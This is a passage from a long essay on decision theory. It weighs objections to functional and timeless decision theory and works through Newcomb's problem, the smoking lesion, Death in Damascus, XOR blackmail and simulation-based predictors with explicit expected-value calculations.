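Vaniver compares this to choosing the cheaper of two hotels. If one price gradually rises, the traveller eventually switches. Demski notes that any theory that picks the option with the highest expected value behaves this way, including CDT. These replies are sound but incomplete. The traveller switches when the two hotels cost the same, so she loses almost nothing by switching slightly too early or too late. But if subjunctive dependence were all or nothing, the expected values themselves would jump. Two-boxing would be better by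 $1,000 on one side of the line, while one-boxing would be better by $979,000 on the other, against a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

If dependence comes in degrees, the leap disappears. When *d* rises smoothly along the series, the agent switches at *d* = 0.001, where both choices have the same expected value. Demski's example of weak dependence is a Scottish agent who two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots heard as children. When she imagines deciding otherwise, she may have to imagine those 10% deciding otherwise too. This slightly changes the statistics that the predictor uses, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast.

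MacAskill could reply that nobody has explained how to determine *d*, and he does call FDT a "promissory note" because it lacks an account of its counterfactuals. In repeated problems, an agent could learn something about *d* by experiment. If she varied her choices by a rule of her own, forecasts based on a good model of her would change with her choices, while forecasts based on nationality would not. Demski suggests that a robot playing many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might more easily conclude that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. He admits that ordinary methods for testing causes would yield this conclusion by accident and not on principle. These methods also can't help an agent who faces a predictor only once. The discontinuity objection therefore defeats an all-or-nothing version of subjunctive dependence,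 and defenders of a graded version still have to explain what determines the degrees.

### When two systems compute the same function

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so it displays −7336 for 6288 + 1048. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If the sign instead marks positive numbers there and its absence marks negative ones, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside either machine determines which description is correct. MacAskill argues that if this holds generally, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how one chooses to interpret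 the predictor's symbols, and FDT recommends one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

The minus sign alone is not much of a problem. However it is interpreted, anyone who sees one display can work out the other, and a different sum would have changed both. One reply to MacAskill compares an agent who says "two boxes" with a simulation of her that says "deux boîtes". The predictor's action depends on what the simulation does, so the agent can work out the consequences of both outputs without first deciding whether the two programs are "really" the same.

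MacAskill expects defenders of the theory to replace "same" with "similar" or "dependent", and thinks the problem will return. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to steps of an algorithm, and if any mapping is allowed, a great many things compute a great many functions. Suppose that some process in the American economy happens to correspond, under some mapping, to an agent's decision procedure. When she imagines a different output, she might have to imagine a different economy as well, which could change the value of an option for reasons unrelated to her choice.

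One way to exclude such mappings might be to allow only those that are simple and that work for inputs nobody has yet tried. A single short rule translates the foreign calculator's display into ours for every sum, whereas we could presumably write a rule matching the economy to someone's deliberation only after tracing both step by step. This restriction would exclude the absurd cases, but simplicity is a matter of degree and may depend on the language in which we write the rule. Demski agrees that a successful account must not make the economy depend on the agent's choice, and regards this requirement as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

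Demski has two replies that make the problem less embarrassing but don't solve it. The first is that other subjects need facts about computation too. For example, anyone who thinks that suffering consists in a certain kind of computation has to be able to say which organisms are performing it. This reply won't persuade people who reject computational theories of the mind. The second is to treat counterfactuals about an agent's own output as part of her model of her situation. Just as a Bayesian doesn't expect the world to determine a unique probability distribution, an FDT agent needn't expect it to determine a unique list of the things that depend on her.

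On this second reply, the agent can act on her own view of which processes track her decision, just as a CDT agent acts on her own view of what causes what. But causal theorists normally suppose that there are causal facts that can make such a view right or wrong. If there are no corresponding facts about computation, two agents with the same evidence could classify the same predictor differently and receive opposite advice, with neither of them mistaken. Demski grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less. The theory therefore still needs a principled limit on mappings to meet MacAskill's objection, although any reasonable limit would give the same answer in the standard examples, where the predictor has deliberately built a model of the agent.

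### How far the function reaches

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that what an FDT agent varies is too abstract. On his reading, the agent asks what would happen if FDT recommended taking both boxes in this problem, rather than what would happen if she took both boxes. Her question therefore concerns every follower of FDT who has ever faced the problem.

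Schwarz illustrates the consequences with a man who is deciding whether to have children and is sure that they would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that he wouldn't exist, and he would much prefer a miserable existence to none. With invented numbers, suppose that existing is worth 100 to him, that having children would reduce this by 30, and that he is 50% confident that his father followed FDT. Under FDT, having children then scores 70 and declining scores 0.5 × 100 = 50. If he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, although his choice can't affect whether he was born. A follower of CDT in his place declines and has a better life.

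The example works partly because FDT doesn't condition on observations, since the man already knows that he exists. It also depends on which decisions count as outputs of the same function, because the man treats his father's decision as varying with his own. Defenders of FDT can't simply deny that the two decisions vary together, because they want an agent to treat the choice of a twin in another room the same way, and Schwarz has stipulated that father and son face the same choice and follow the same rule. They can reply that real fathers and sons rarely reason so much alike, but that makes the case unlikely and doesn't show what is wrong with it.

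Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility and requires no impossible change in what a function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using other decision functions and copies whichever does best. They reply that the predictor modelled her actual function, so she would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently. This reply is convincing if she imagines switching functions after the forecast. But if she imagines having always been a different kind of person, the predictor would have studied that person, and ordinary causal reasoning connects her character to the forecast.

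Schwarz's suggestion therefore handles Newcomb's problem and spares the unhappy son. It does not cover the twin prisoner's dilemma when the twins have no common history, because if one twin had a different character, the other's would stay the same. The abstract function matters most in such cases. Someone without the intuition that distant strangers should cooperate if they reason alike has little reason to accept the function.

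He also notes that philosophers understand suppositions about particular events at particular times fairly well, but have no good model for supposing something as general as a change in what a function returns everywhere. Say FDT recommends one act in problem P and another in problem Q. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether an agent who imagines a different recommendation in P may keep the recommendation in Q fixed. If she may not, she might choose an act in P because of the benefits of some other act in Q.

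### Drescher's digit of pi

The same uncertainty about what to keep fixed had already arisen in TDT. In an earlier blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky told the agent to choose as though she controlled the output of her own computation and of every computation dependent on it. When Drescher asked what "dependent" meant, Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that another computation depends on the agent's if supposing that hers has a given output would let her infer, from the logical facts she already knows, something new about the other's output.

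In February 2010 Drescher published a counterexample to this definition. It uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before she chooses. An infallible predictor simulates her to determine whether she would take only box B if she saw a million dollars in it. The predictor also picks an enormous number *i* at random and computes whether the *i*th digit of pi is zero. The agent learns *i* but can't compute the digit, so she assigns a 10% probability to its being zero. The predictor fills box B if either the agent would take only that box or the digit is zero, but not both.

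| | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would take one box | Box B empty | Box B full |
| Agent would take both | Box B full | Box B empty |

The agent sees the million. She can now infer that the digit is nonzero if she takes one box and zero if she takes both. The digit of pi therefore depends on her decision, by Yudkowsky's definition. If she cares enough about the digit being zero, perhaps because she has a large bet on it, then under TDT she should take both boxes to make it zero, even though she has no control over the digits of pi.

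Drescher illustrates the mistake with many trials, each with a different agent and a different digit. The digit is zero for about 10% of one-boxers and about 10% of two-boxers, but 90% of the one-boxers find a million dollars and only 10% of the two-boxers do. In the discussion someone objected that every two-boxer who sees a million also has a zero. That is true, but only because a two-boxer doesn't see a million unless the digit is zero. An agent who takes both boxes to obtain a zero is reasoning like the EDT agent who gives up smoking to avoid having the lesion. TDT's causal graph was meant to prevent this kind of reasoning, but the definition of dependence allowed it.

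Yudkowsky accepted that this part of his theory was unfinished and proposed two repairs. One was to map which mathematical facts make others true. The other, which he preferred, was to distinguish what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what she learns by observation. She knows about the link between her decision and the digit only because she has looked into the box. So she should model the box's contents as a physical effect of both her decision and the digit. When she imagines a different decision, the contents change and the digit stays the same.

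He supported this repair with another example. A reliable informant tells the agent that she and "Agent X" will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Agent X may be nothing more than a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the informant may have discovered the match by simulating her and comparing the result with the paper. If she cooperated, the paper would still read "Defect". Things are different if she can examine her own code and Agent X's and prove that they give the same output before she knows what it is. Yudkowsky's tentative principle was that her decision controls something only if the correlation between them arises without anyone having already computed the decision. Otherwise, he observed, she could end up "controlling" the price of fish. (Not everyone agreed. One participant argued that she should cooperate regardless, because the informant has left only mutual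 cooperation and mutual defection as possibilities, which is the reasoning of an EDT agent.)

Drescher doubted that mathematical reasoning and observation are distinct. Someone who reads a theorem off the screen of an automatic theorem prover has observed a physical object, but surely she may use the theorem. A predictor could also tell the agent, as a mathematical fact, that the laws and initial state of the universe lead to a million dollars in this box. She could then infer the link to the digit of pi without looking. Drescher also asked why TDT needed the causal graph at all if it had a reliable way to tell what would follow from a mathematical supposition, since it could apply that method directly to the whole problem. Dai replied that this was basically what he had done in UDT.

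Yudkowsky called his rule somewhat ad hoc and hoped it was a special case of something more elegant, which Yudkowsky and Soares did not supply in 2017. They require an FDT agent to imagine changes in "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on her output, but they set aside how she identifies those things. She can usually identify them in cases involving twins or simulators. In Drescher's problem, a plausible rule for identifying them makes her take both boxes for the sake of a digit that is the same whatever she does. This cuts her chance of finding the million from 90% to 10%.

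## How timeless and functional decision theory compute a choice

An agent can follow TDT or FDT without a general account of what varies with her decision, as long as she has a graph of the dependencies in her situation. Each theory then gives an exact procedure for turning the graph into a choice. The two procedures are nearly the same, and both modify the "do" calculation that represents CDT.

### TDT's procedure

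Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the procedure in three steps. The agent draws a causal graph that includes nodes for computations whose outputs she doesn't know. She conditions on the starting state of her own decision computation. Then she sets the node for that computation's output to each available act in turn and picks the act with the highest expected utility.

A causal graph needs nodes for computations to make correct predictions, even when no choice is involved. The graph requires an observer to treat two events as independent if neither causes the other and she has observed all their common causes. This is wrong for the calculators on Mars and Venus. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, two calculators are about to multiply 678 by 987, and an observer who has inspected both knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each a probability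 of 50%. If her graph contains only physical causes, she has to give a probability of 25% to seeing 669,186 on the first display and 669,168 on the second. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 in that event at $25, though it is worth less than ten cents because the displays will almost certainly match. Adding a node for the product, with an arrow to each display, corrects the mistake, because both displays now depend on something she hasn't observed.

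Yudkowsky adds that such a node must stand for a computation with all its inputs filled in, so that it has only one output. The node could stand for 678 × 987, for example, but not for multiplication in general.

The agent's decision gets a node of the same kind. In Yudkowsky's example, Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. An experimenter copies him at 7am, runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fills or empties box B accordingly. Andy himself chooses at 8am. The graph has a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's own. Another arrow runs from the copy's choice to box B. An onlooker who thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box will also think box B is 60% likely to be full, and Andy can use the same graph to think about himself.

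Yudkowsky contrasts Andy with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand of these games. Bob easily predicts what is in box B from what each player does. When his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which the contents of the box have no connection with his choice. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. Bob can reply that predicting and choosing are different tasks, and that only someone who is choosing needs to know what their act would change. Yudkowsky partly allows for this reply, since he says one can accept his diagrams without accepting his rule for choosing.

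In the second step, the agent conditions on the beliefs, desires and way of reasoning from which her deliberation starts. Her genes and upbringing affect her decision through these factors, so once she has taken them into account, she learns nothing more about her genes from her choice. This step builds the tickle defence into the theory. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who notices that she wants to smoke can conclude that she has the lesion before she considers either act. Her chance of escaping cancer is then 1% whatever she does. Smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and abstaining is worth $10,000, so she smokes.

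The tickle defence led followers of EDT to two-box, but it doesn't have that effect here. An agent can know everything about her state when she starts deliberating and still not know what she will decide, just as the observer could inspect a calculator without knowing the product. She remains uncertain about the output node, which still has an arrow to the prediction.

The third step is the intervention. In words, TDT's formula is:

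**TDT:** choose the act *a* that maximises the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of U(*o*) × P(*o* if this computation's output were *a*, given the rest of the universe)

The intervention cuts the output off from everything that leads to it, including the comparison of options. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a 2009 reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky explains why this matters. Suppose an agent has acts numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each worth its own number. She works out that act 7 is worth 7 and then considers act 6. If she may draw any valid inference from "I choose act 6", she can reason that she always picks the best option, that an option worth 7 is available, and that act 6 must therefore be worth at least 7, although it is worth only 6. The intervention prevents this by letting her reason only from her output to what follows from it, and not back to its causes.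 In Newcomb's problem, what follows includes both her own act and the prediction.

In the same reply, Yudkowsky uses the argument from calculators to answer the criticism that TDT assumes its answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that all instances of the computation change together. If an agent has inspected her own code and the predictor's, and her choice still correlates with the prediction, the graph needs an unobserved common ancestor, and the output of her computation is the obvious candidate. He invites anyone who disagrees to produce another graph that fits the same facts. This is a good defence of including the node, but it doesn't show that she should intervene there instead of on her physical act further down the graph, as a causal decision theorist could do with the same graph. TDT relies on the arguments about precommitment and self-endorsement to justify that choice.

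### FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT in the same form as CDT:

- **CDT:** choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
- **FDT:** choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*))

As before, V is the utility of the outcome, E is an expected value and *x* is what the agent has observed. *P* is her probability distribution over physical events and the outputs of mathematical functions, so it might include a variable for 6288 + 1048 with nearly all of its probability on 7336. *G* is a graph showing how each variable responds to changes in the others, whether the dependence is causal, logical or of some other kind. The quotation marks, which replace underlining in the original, show that "FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" is the name of a node. The node stands for whatever FDT returns on these inputs.

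The formulas differ in two places. A CDT agent intervenes on a physical act, and an FDT agent intervenes on the output of a function. A CDT agent also conditions on her observation, while in FDT the observation appears only in the name of the node. This second difference matters when an agent can see the result of a prediction before she chooses, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which a later section discusses. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that picks whole policies instead of single acts, but it gives the same answers in all the cases below.)

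FDT's developers would have preferred not to use the graph *G*. An agent would instead suppose that the sentence "FDT returns *a* on these inputs" is true and work out what follows, much as one might ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of that operation, so FDT requires the graph as an input. CDT requires a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment. FDT's developers acknowledge that FDT has no equivalent method.

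The formula looks circular in two ways. One is that the node's name includes *P* and *G*, while the node is itself part of *P* and *G*. A complete model still doesn't need to contain an endless series of nested copies of itself, because a program can construct and use a full description of itself, as the mathematician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938. The standard technique, "quining", divides the program into instructions and a stored text. The instructions are to write out the stored text once as it is and once in quotation marks. If the stored text is a copy of the instructions, the result is the whole program, so the program can produce its full description without storing it.

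The agent can work out what FDT returns without already knowing the answer, so the second apparent circularity is not a real one. She uses a variable for FDT's output. She sets it to "one box" and computes the expected utility, then sets it to "two boxes" and does the same. FDT returns the act with the higher expected utility, and she learns which act that is only at the end. The calculation takes one pass for each act and never calls itself.

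### Newcomb's problem

In an FDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function node to her act and to the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. If she sets the node to "one box", she takes one box for certain and box B is full with probability 99%. If she sets it to "two boxes", she takes both and box B is full with probability 1%.

An EDT agent uses the same probabilities, so the expected utilities are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and the FDT agent takes one box. A TDT agent gets the same figures, but her graph needs an arrow from her computation to the prediction that gives the two a 99% chance of matching. Yudkowsky calls this device somewhat ad hoc.

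An EDT agent gets these figures only if she has some doubt about what she will do. An FDT agent's figures don't depend on her expectations about herself, because the intervention overrides whatever probability she had given to her output. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes she nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, and she would expect to end up $900 poorer. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 whatever she believed beforehand.

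A common objection is that an FDT agent should take both boxes once she is confident of her own choice. She can follow the argument above, so she is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore about 99% certain that box B is full. If she holds that probability fixed, as CDT does, one box is worth $990,000 and two are worth $991,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that for her to take both boxes, FDT would have to return "two boxes" on her inputs. The predictor was modelling FDT on those inputs, so when she evaluates two-boxing she imagines a scenario in which box B is probably empty. Two-boxing is therefore still worth $11,000, not $1,000 more than she expects to find. She imagines the empty box only to evaluate an option she is going to reject, without believing that the box is empty or that her choice sends a signal into the past.

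This reply shows that FDT is consistent, but a two-boxer can still object that the agent thinks there is a million dollars in the box and leaves $1,000 behind. However, her confidence that the box is full depends on her rejecting the two-boxer's argument. If that argument could persuade her, the predictor would probably have foreseen this, and she would have no reason to expect a full box. So she can't reason from her 99% confidence to taking both boxes and still keep that confidence. This doesn't apply if she can see the million, and the objection is much harder to answer in that case.

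### Lesions and where the arrows go

The smoking lesion problem has the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem, so EDT and CDT agents can reuse their calculations. An FDT agent can't, because her graph for the smoking lesion has no path from the decision function to the cancer.

The full calculation is a little more complicated, since the lesion works by changing what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and −$1 to people without it. These are different inputs to FDT, so there are two function nodes, one for each set of desires, and the lesion determines which of them controls the agent's act. The agent can't tell which desires she has. Say that she has the smoker's desires and that she gives the lesion a probability of *p*. She also thinks, with probability *q*, that people without the lesion would smoke. Using her own values,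 she gets:

- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Abstain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. If *p* is one half and *q* is zero, the totals are $500,500 for smoking and $500,000 for not smoking. The advantage is less than $1,000 because she doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and if she lacks it, a different function controls her act. TDT as Yudkowsky formulated it doesn't cover an agent who can't observe her own desires. A TDT agent who can observe them knows that *p* is 1, which gives the $11,000 and $10,000 calculated earlier.

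Soares and Levinstein use a harder case, which Joyce discussed in 2012, to show how much depends on the graph. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population have a lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake, and 80% of them shoot and miss. Of everyone else, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0. Two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so a follower of EDT values shooting at about −16.7 and refrains.

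No arrow should run from the lesion to the FDT agent's function node, because a function's output for given inputs is fixed and no lesion can change it. If people with the lesion behave differently, something other than the function must sometimes be controlling them. Soares and Levinstein suppose that a proportion *y* of people, with or without the lesion, automatically shoot or refrain regardless of what FDT recommends, and that the lesion affects only which of these they do. FDT's output then affects only the remaining 1 − *y*. If they shoot, this adds (1 − *y*) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 × (1 − *y*) to expected utility, so FDT recommends shooting.

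They concede that filling in the story differently could produce a different answer. In their treatment of a similar case, from the philosopher Andy Egan, the answer also depends on the details. An agent can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. She would welcome that, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. If being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do such things, then whether she is one depends on what her decision function returns, and under FDT she should not press. If psychopathy is instead a brain condition that partly controls what people do, the graph resembles the one for the despot, and she may have reason to press. FDT's formula is precise, but in cases like these the answer depends mostly on how the graph is drawn, which the formula doesn't specify.

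### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper popularised a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had always expected to find him. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly and has already written down where he will look for the agent. The agent can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her.

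| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

An FDT agent imagines Death's appointment changing with her decision, so she values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000, and she stays. An EDT agent also stays, because she is certain to die whichever city she chooses.

A follower of CDT has no such easy answer. Let *s* be the probability that she stays, which is also the probability that Death will be in Damascus. She treats his location as independent of her act, so her estimates are:

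- Stay: (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000
- Flee: *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she is 90% confident that she will stay, fleeing looks far better, at $899,000 against $100,000. When she notices this, she becomes more confident that she will flee, and that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying more attractive. Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius hold that she should keep revising her beliefs until they settle. This happens when the two estimates are equal, at *s* = 0.5005. She is then 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee, and each option appears to be worth $499,500. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $500,500, which is right only if staying counts as a gain of $1,000 and fleeing costs nothing.)

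Gibbard and Harper accepted that CDT is unstable here and thought the instability reflects the man's situation, because whichever city he chooses, he would have lived had he chosen the other. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is true only if one imagines his choice changing while Death's prediction stays the same. The two sides disagree about whether to imagine it that way, so neither should expect its argument to persuade the other.

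It isn't obvious that CDT gives bad advice about fleeing. Soares and Levinstein report that Joyce thinks an agent whose beliefs have settled may either stay or flee, and that Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein themselves assume that she acts at random in proportion to her beliefs, because they think her beliefs about herself should match what she does. On that assumption, she wastes $1,000 nearly half the time. On Joyce's view, she may stay and save the money, so the remaining complaint is that CDT allows her to pay $1,000 for nothing.

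Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, devised a more troublesome variation. For $1, the agent can buy a truly random coin and use it to choose the city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it gives her a 50% chance of survival. Without it, she is certain to die. With the payoffs above, the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499, and an agent who follows EDT or FDT buys it.

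A follower of CDT also correctly values the coin at $499,499, but she turns it down because she values going without it at $499,500. She would turn it down whatever she believed, because her method values the coin at the average of staying and fleeing, minus $1, and an average is never higher than the better of the two options. She therefore gives up a 50% chance of survival to save $1, even though she fully expects to die.

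Yudkowsky and Soares say that this mismatch between a CDT agent's beliefs and the scenarios she imagines is a reason to distrust her theory. But a mismatch can't be a fault in itself. An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem also believes that the box is full while imagining an empty one, and anyone who smokes in the smoking lesion problem ignores a correlation she believes in. The mismatch is a problem in the coin case because it harms the agent so much. A causal decision theorist could insist that the agent would live if she went to the right city, but the agent can't find out which city that is, and she knows that she won't pick it. The coin case is some of the best evidence against the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend, partly because it doesn't depend on intuitions about Newcomb's problem.

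Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case that covers every standard version. Survival is now worth $1,000, and travel between the two cities is free. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001, and if she dies there she can talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Olympus is worth $500 if Death is waiting there and −$1 if he isn't. Either city is worth $0 if Death is there and $1,000 if he is somewhere else. Wherever Death is, both cities are worth more than Olympus, so CDT rules it out and the agent dies with nothing. A follower of EDT or FDT climbs the mountain and gets $500. This case is weaker evidence than the coin, however, because CDT rejects Olympus by the same dominance argument that supports two-boxing, and those who accept that argument in Newcomb's problem can accept it here.

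### XOR blackmail

The coin supports EDT as much as FDT. To separate the two, Yudkowsky and Soares use a problem invented by Soares and Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if either the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both. This condition is an "exclusive or", abbreviated to XOR. The letter explains all of this. Should an agent who receives it pay?

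| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An FDT agent compares the two rows. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. No arrow runs from her decision function to the termites, so *t* is the same in both rows.

- Pay: an expected loss of *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000
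- Refuse: an expected loss of *t* × $1,000,000

A policy of paying therefore costs (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average. If *t* is 10%, someone who would pay expects to lose $100,900 and someone who would refuse expects to lose $100,000. (Soares and Levinstein say that an agent who pays and has termites loses $1,001,000, but in that case no letter arrives and she has nothing to pay.)

A CDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. She takes the letter as given, and paying can't get rid of termites, so refusing saves exactly $1,000 however likely she now thinks they are. If both agents refuse and have termites, they disagree about what would have happened had they paid. The CDT agent thinks she would still have received the letter, which means that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks that if she had been going to pay, the letter would never have come.

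A follower of EDT pays because, given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence can't help her, because termites don't affect what she wants. The correlation comes from the rule for sending the letter, so it remains however well she knows her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she will refuse only if she is already certain that she won't pay, because she then can't calculate probabilities conditional on paying.

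EDT's defenders can point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose a million. One-boxers cite the same sort of record in Newcomb's problem, and an FDT agent who relies on it there has to explain why she disregards it here. She can reply that it leaves out everyone who received no letter. With *t* at 10%, about 100 in every 1,000 people have termites, whether they would pay or refuse, but the other 900 payers each hand over $1,000. Drescher's trials with the digit of pi, where the predictor filled the box by a similar rule, illustrate the same point. But this reply works only if someone holding the letter should still care about the people who never got one, and EDT's defenders can deny this.

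They have more difficulty with what EDT itself recommends before any letter is sent. Deciding to refuse then gives the agent no evidence about termites, so she compares the same two rows as the FDT agent. With *t* at 10%, she would spend up to $900 on a binding promise never to pay. If she hasn't made one when the letter comes, she pays, and a predictor who knows this can collect $1,000 from her whenever such a rumour is false.

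## Predictors that simulate the agent

Newcomb's problem does not specify how the predictor makes her forecasts. The easiest method to reason about is an exact simulation, like the copy of Andy that the experimenter ran. The predictor shows the copy two simulated boxes and fills the real box B if and only if the copy takes only one. The copy has all the agent's memories and faces what looks like the same choice.

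Under TDT and FDT, the agent and the copy are two instances of one function, so she compares getting $1,000,000 if both take one box with getting $1,000 if both take two. The copy would make the same comparison and reach the same answer, so she doesn't need to know which of the two she is, assign a probability to being the copy, or know whether the copy is conscious.

### The agent who may be the simulation

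A follower of CDT can also take one box here, for a different reason. If the copy can't tell that it is a copy, the agent can't rule out being the copy herself. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty. The copy chooses before the predictor acts, so this involves no backward causation.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers himself a one-boxer and says that the simulation argument is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he points out that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend had an even number of letters. A reliable predictor would therefore need a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. The statistician Radford Neal works out the argument in detail in *When to Take One Box, When to Take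 Two* (2026), as part of a defence of CDT.

Let *q* be the agent's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that even then she wants the real person to get as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, one-boxing gains the real person $1,000,000. If she is the real person, it costs her $1,000. So CDT favours one box when

*q* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000

A CDT agent one-boxes if her probability *q* of being simulated is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. The dominance argument for two-boxing no longer applies, because taking both boxes is better if she is real and worse if she is simulated. With a single simulation, Neal sets *q* at one half, which makes one-boxing better by $499,500. The difference under FDT is $999,000, twice as much, because the CDT agent counts the effects of only one of the two instances.

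Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that an agent who thinks she may be the simulation controls either her own physical act or the prediction, but not both. A TDT or FDT agent instead treats her choice as settling both.

### How likely is it that she is the simulation?

The CDT agent needs a value for *q*, but the right value isn't always obvious. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails she simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes one box. On heads she fills it at random. Her forecasts are right 75% of the time.

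An agent in front of the boxes might be in any of three positions: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake someone once or twice depending on a coin toss, and she can't remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at one half and give a probability of one quarter to being the simulation. "Thirders" give each of the three positions a probability of one third.

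With a million at stake, an agent who follows CDT takes one box on either view. But suppose that box B may hold only $2,500. Someone who always takes one box then averages 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, and someone who always takes both averages 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. The CDT agent's estimate of what she gains by taking one box is:

- as a thirder: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $167
- as a halfer: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

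So the halfer takes both boxes and does worse on average. An FDT agent compares $1,875 with $1,625 and can ignore the dispute. Armstrong (2011) similarly proposed working out what people should do in the Sleeping Beauty problem without first settling the probabilities.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if a prediction depends on the agent's policy in a way that simulations could reproduce, a thirder who follows CDT can always settle on the policy that does best on average. They extend this result to any dependence that changes smoothly with her policy. However, she may also be able to settle on worse policies.

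Neal's variation on Newcomb's problem shows how this can happen. The predictor runs three simulations of the agent and predicts the majority choice. Suppose the agent expects every other instance of herself to take both boxes. If she is one of the simulations, changing her choice won't change the majority. If she is the real person, a one-in-four chance, taking one box costs her $1,000. Two-boxing therefore looks better by $250 on average, so every instance takes both boxes and the real person gets $1,000. An FDT agent imagines all four instances changing together, so she avoids this outcome.

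Neal points out that with three simulations, the best policy is for each instance to take one box with a probability of about 99.983%. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box, because the real person occasionally gets the extra $1,000 while the simulations' majority choice almost never changes. He thinks this refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who necessarily makes one choice. But it isn't a problem for FDT, because an FDT agent can treat the probability itself as her function's output and let each instance make its own random draw.

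### What the simulation argument assumes

Neal's argument relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If simulations have no experiences, an agent who knows that she has experiences knows that she is real, and under CDT she should take both boxes. But she doesn't need much confidence in functionalism to favor one-boxing. If she thinks it has a 1% chance of being true, and that she would have a 50% chance of being the simulation if it were, then *q* is 0.5%. One-boxing still gains $5,000 on average and costs $995.

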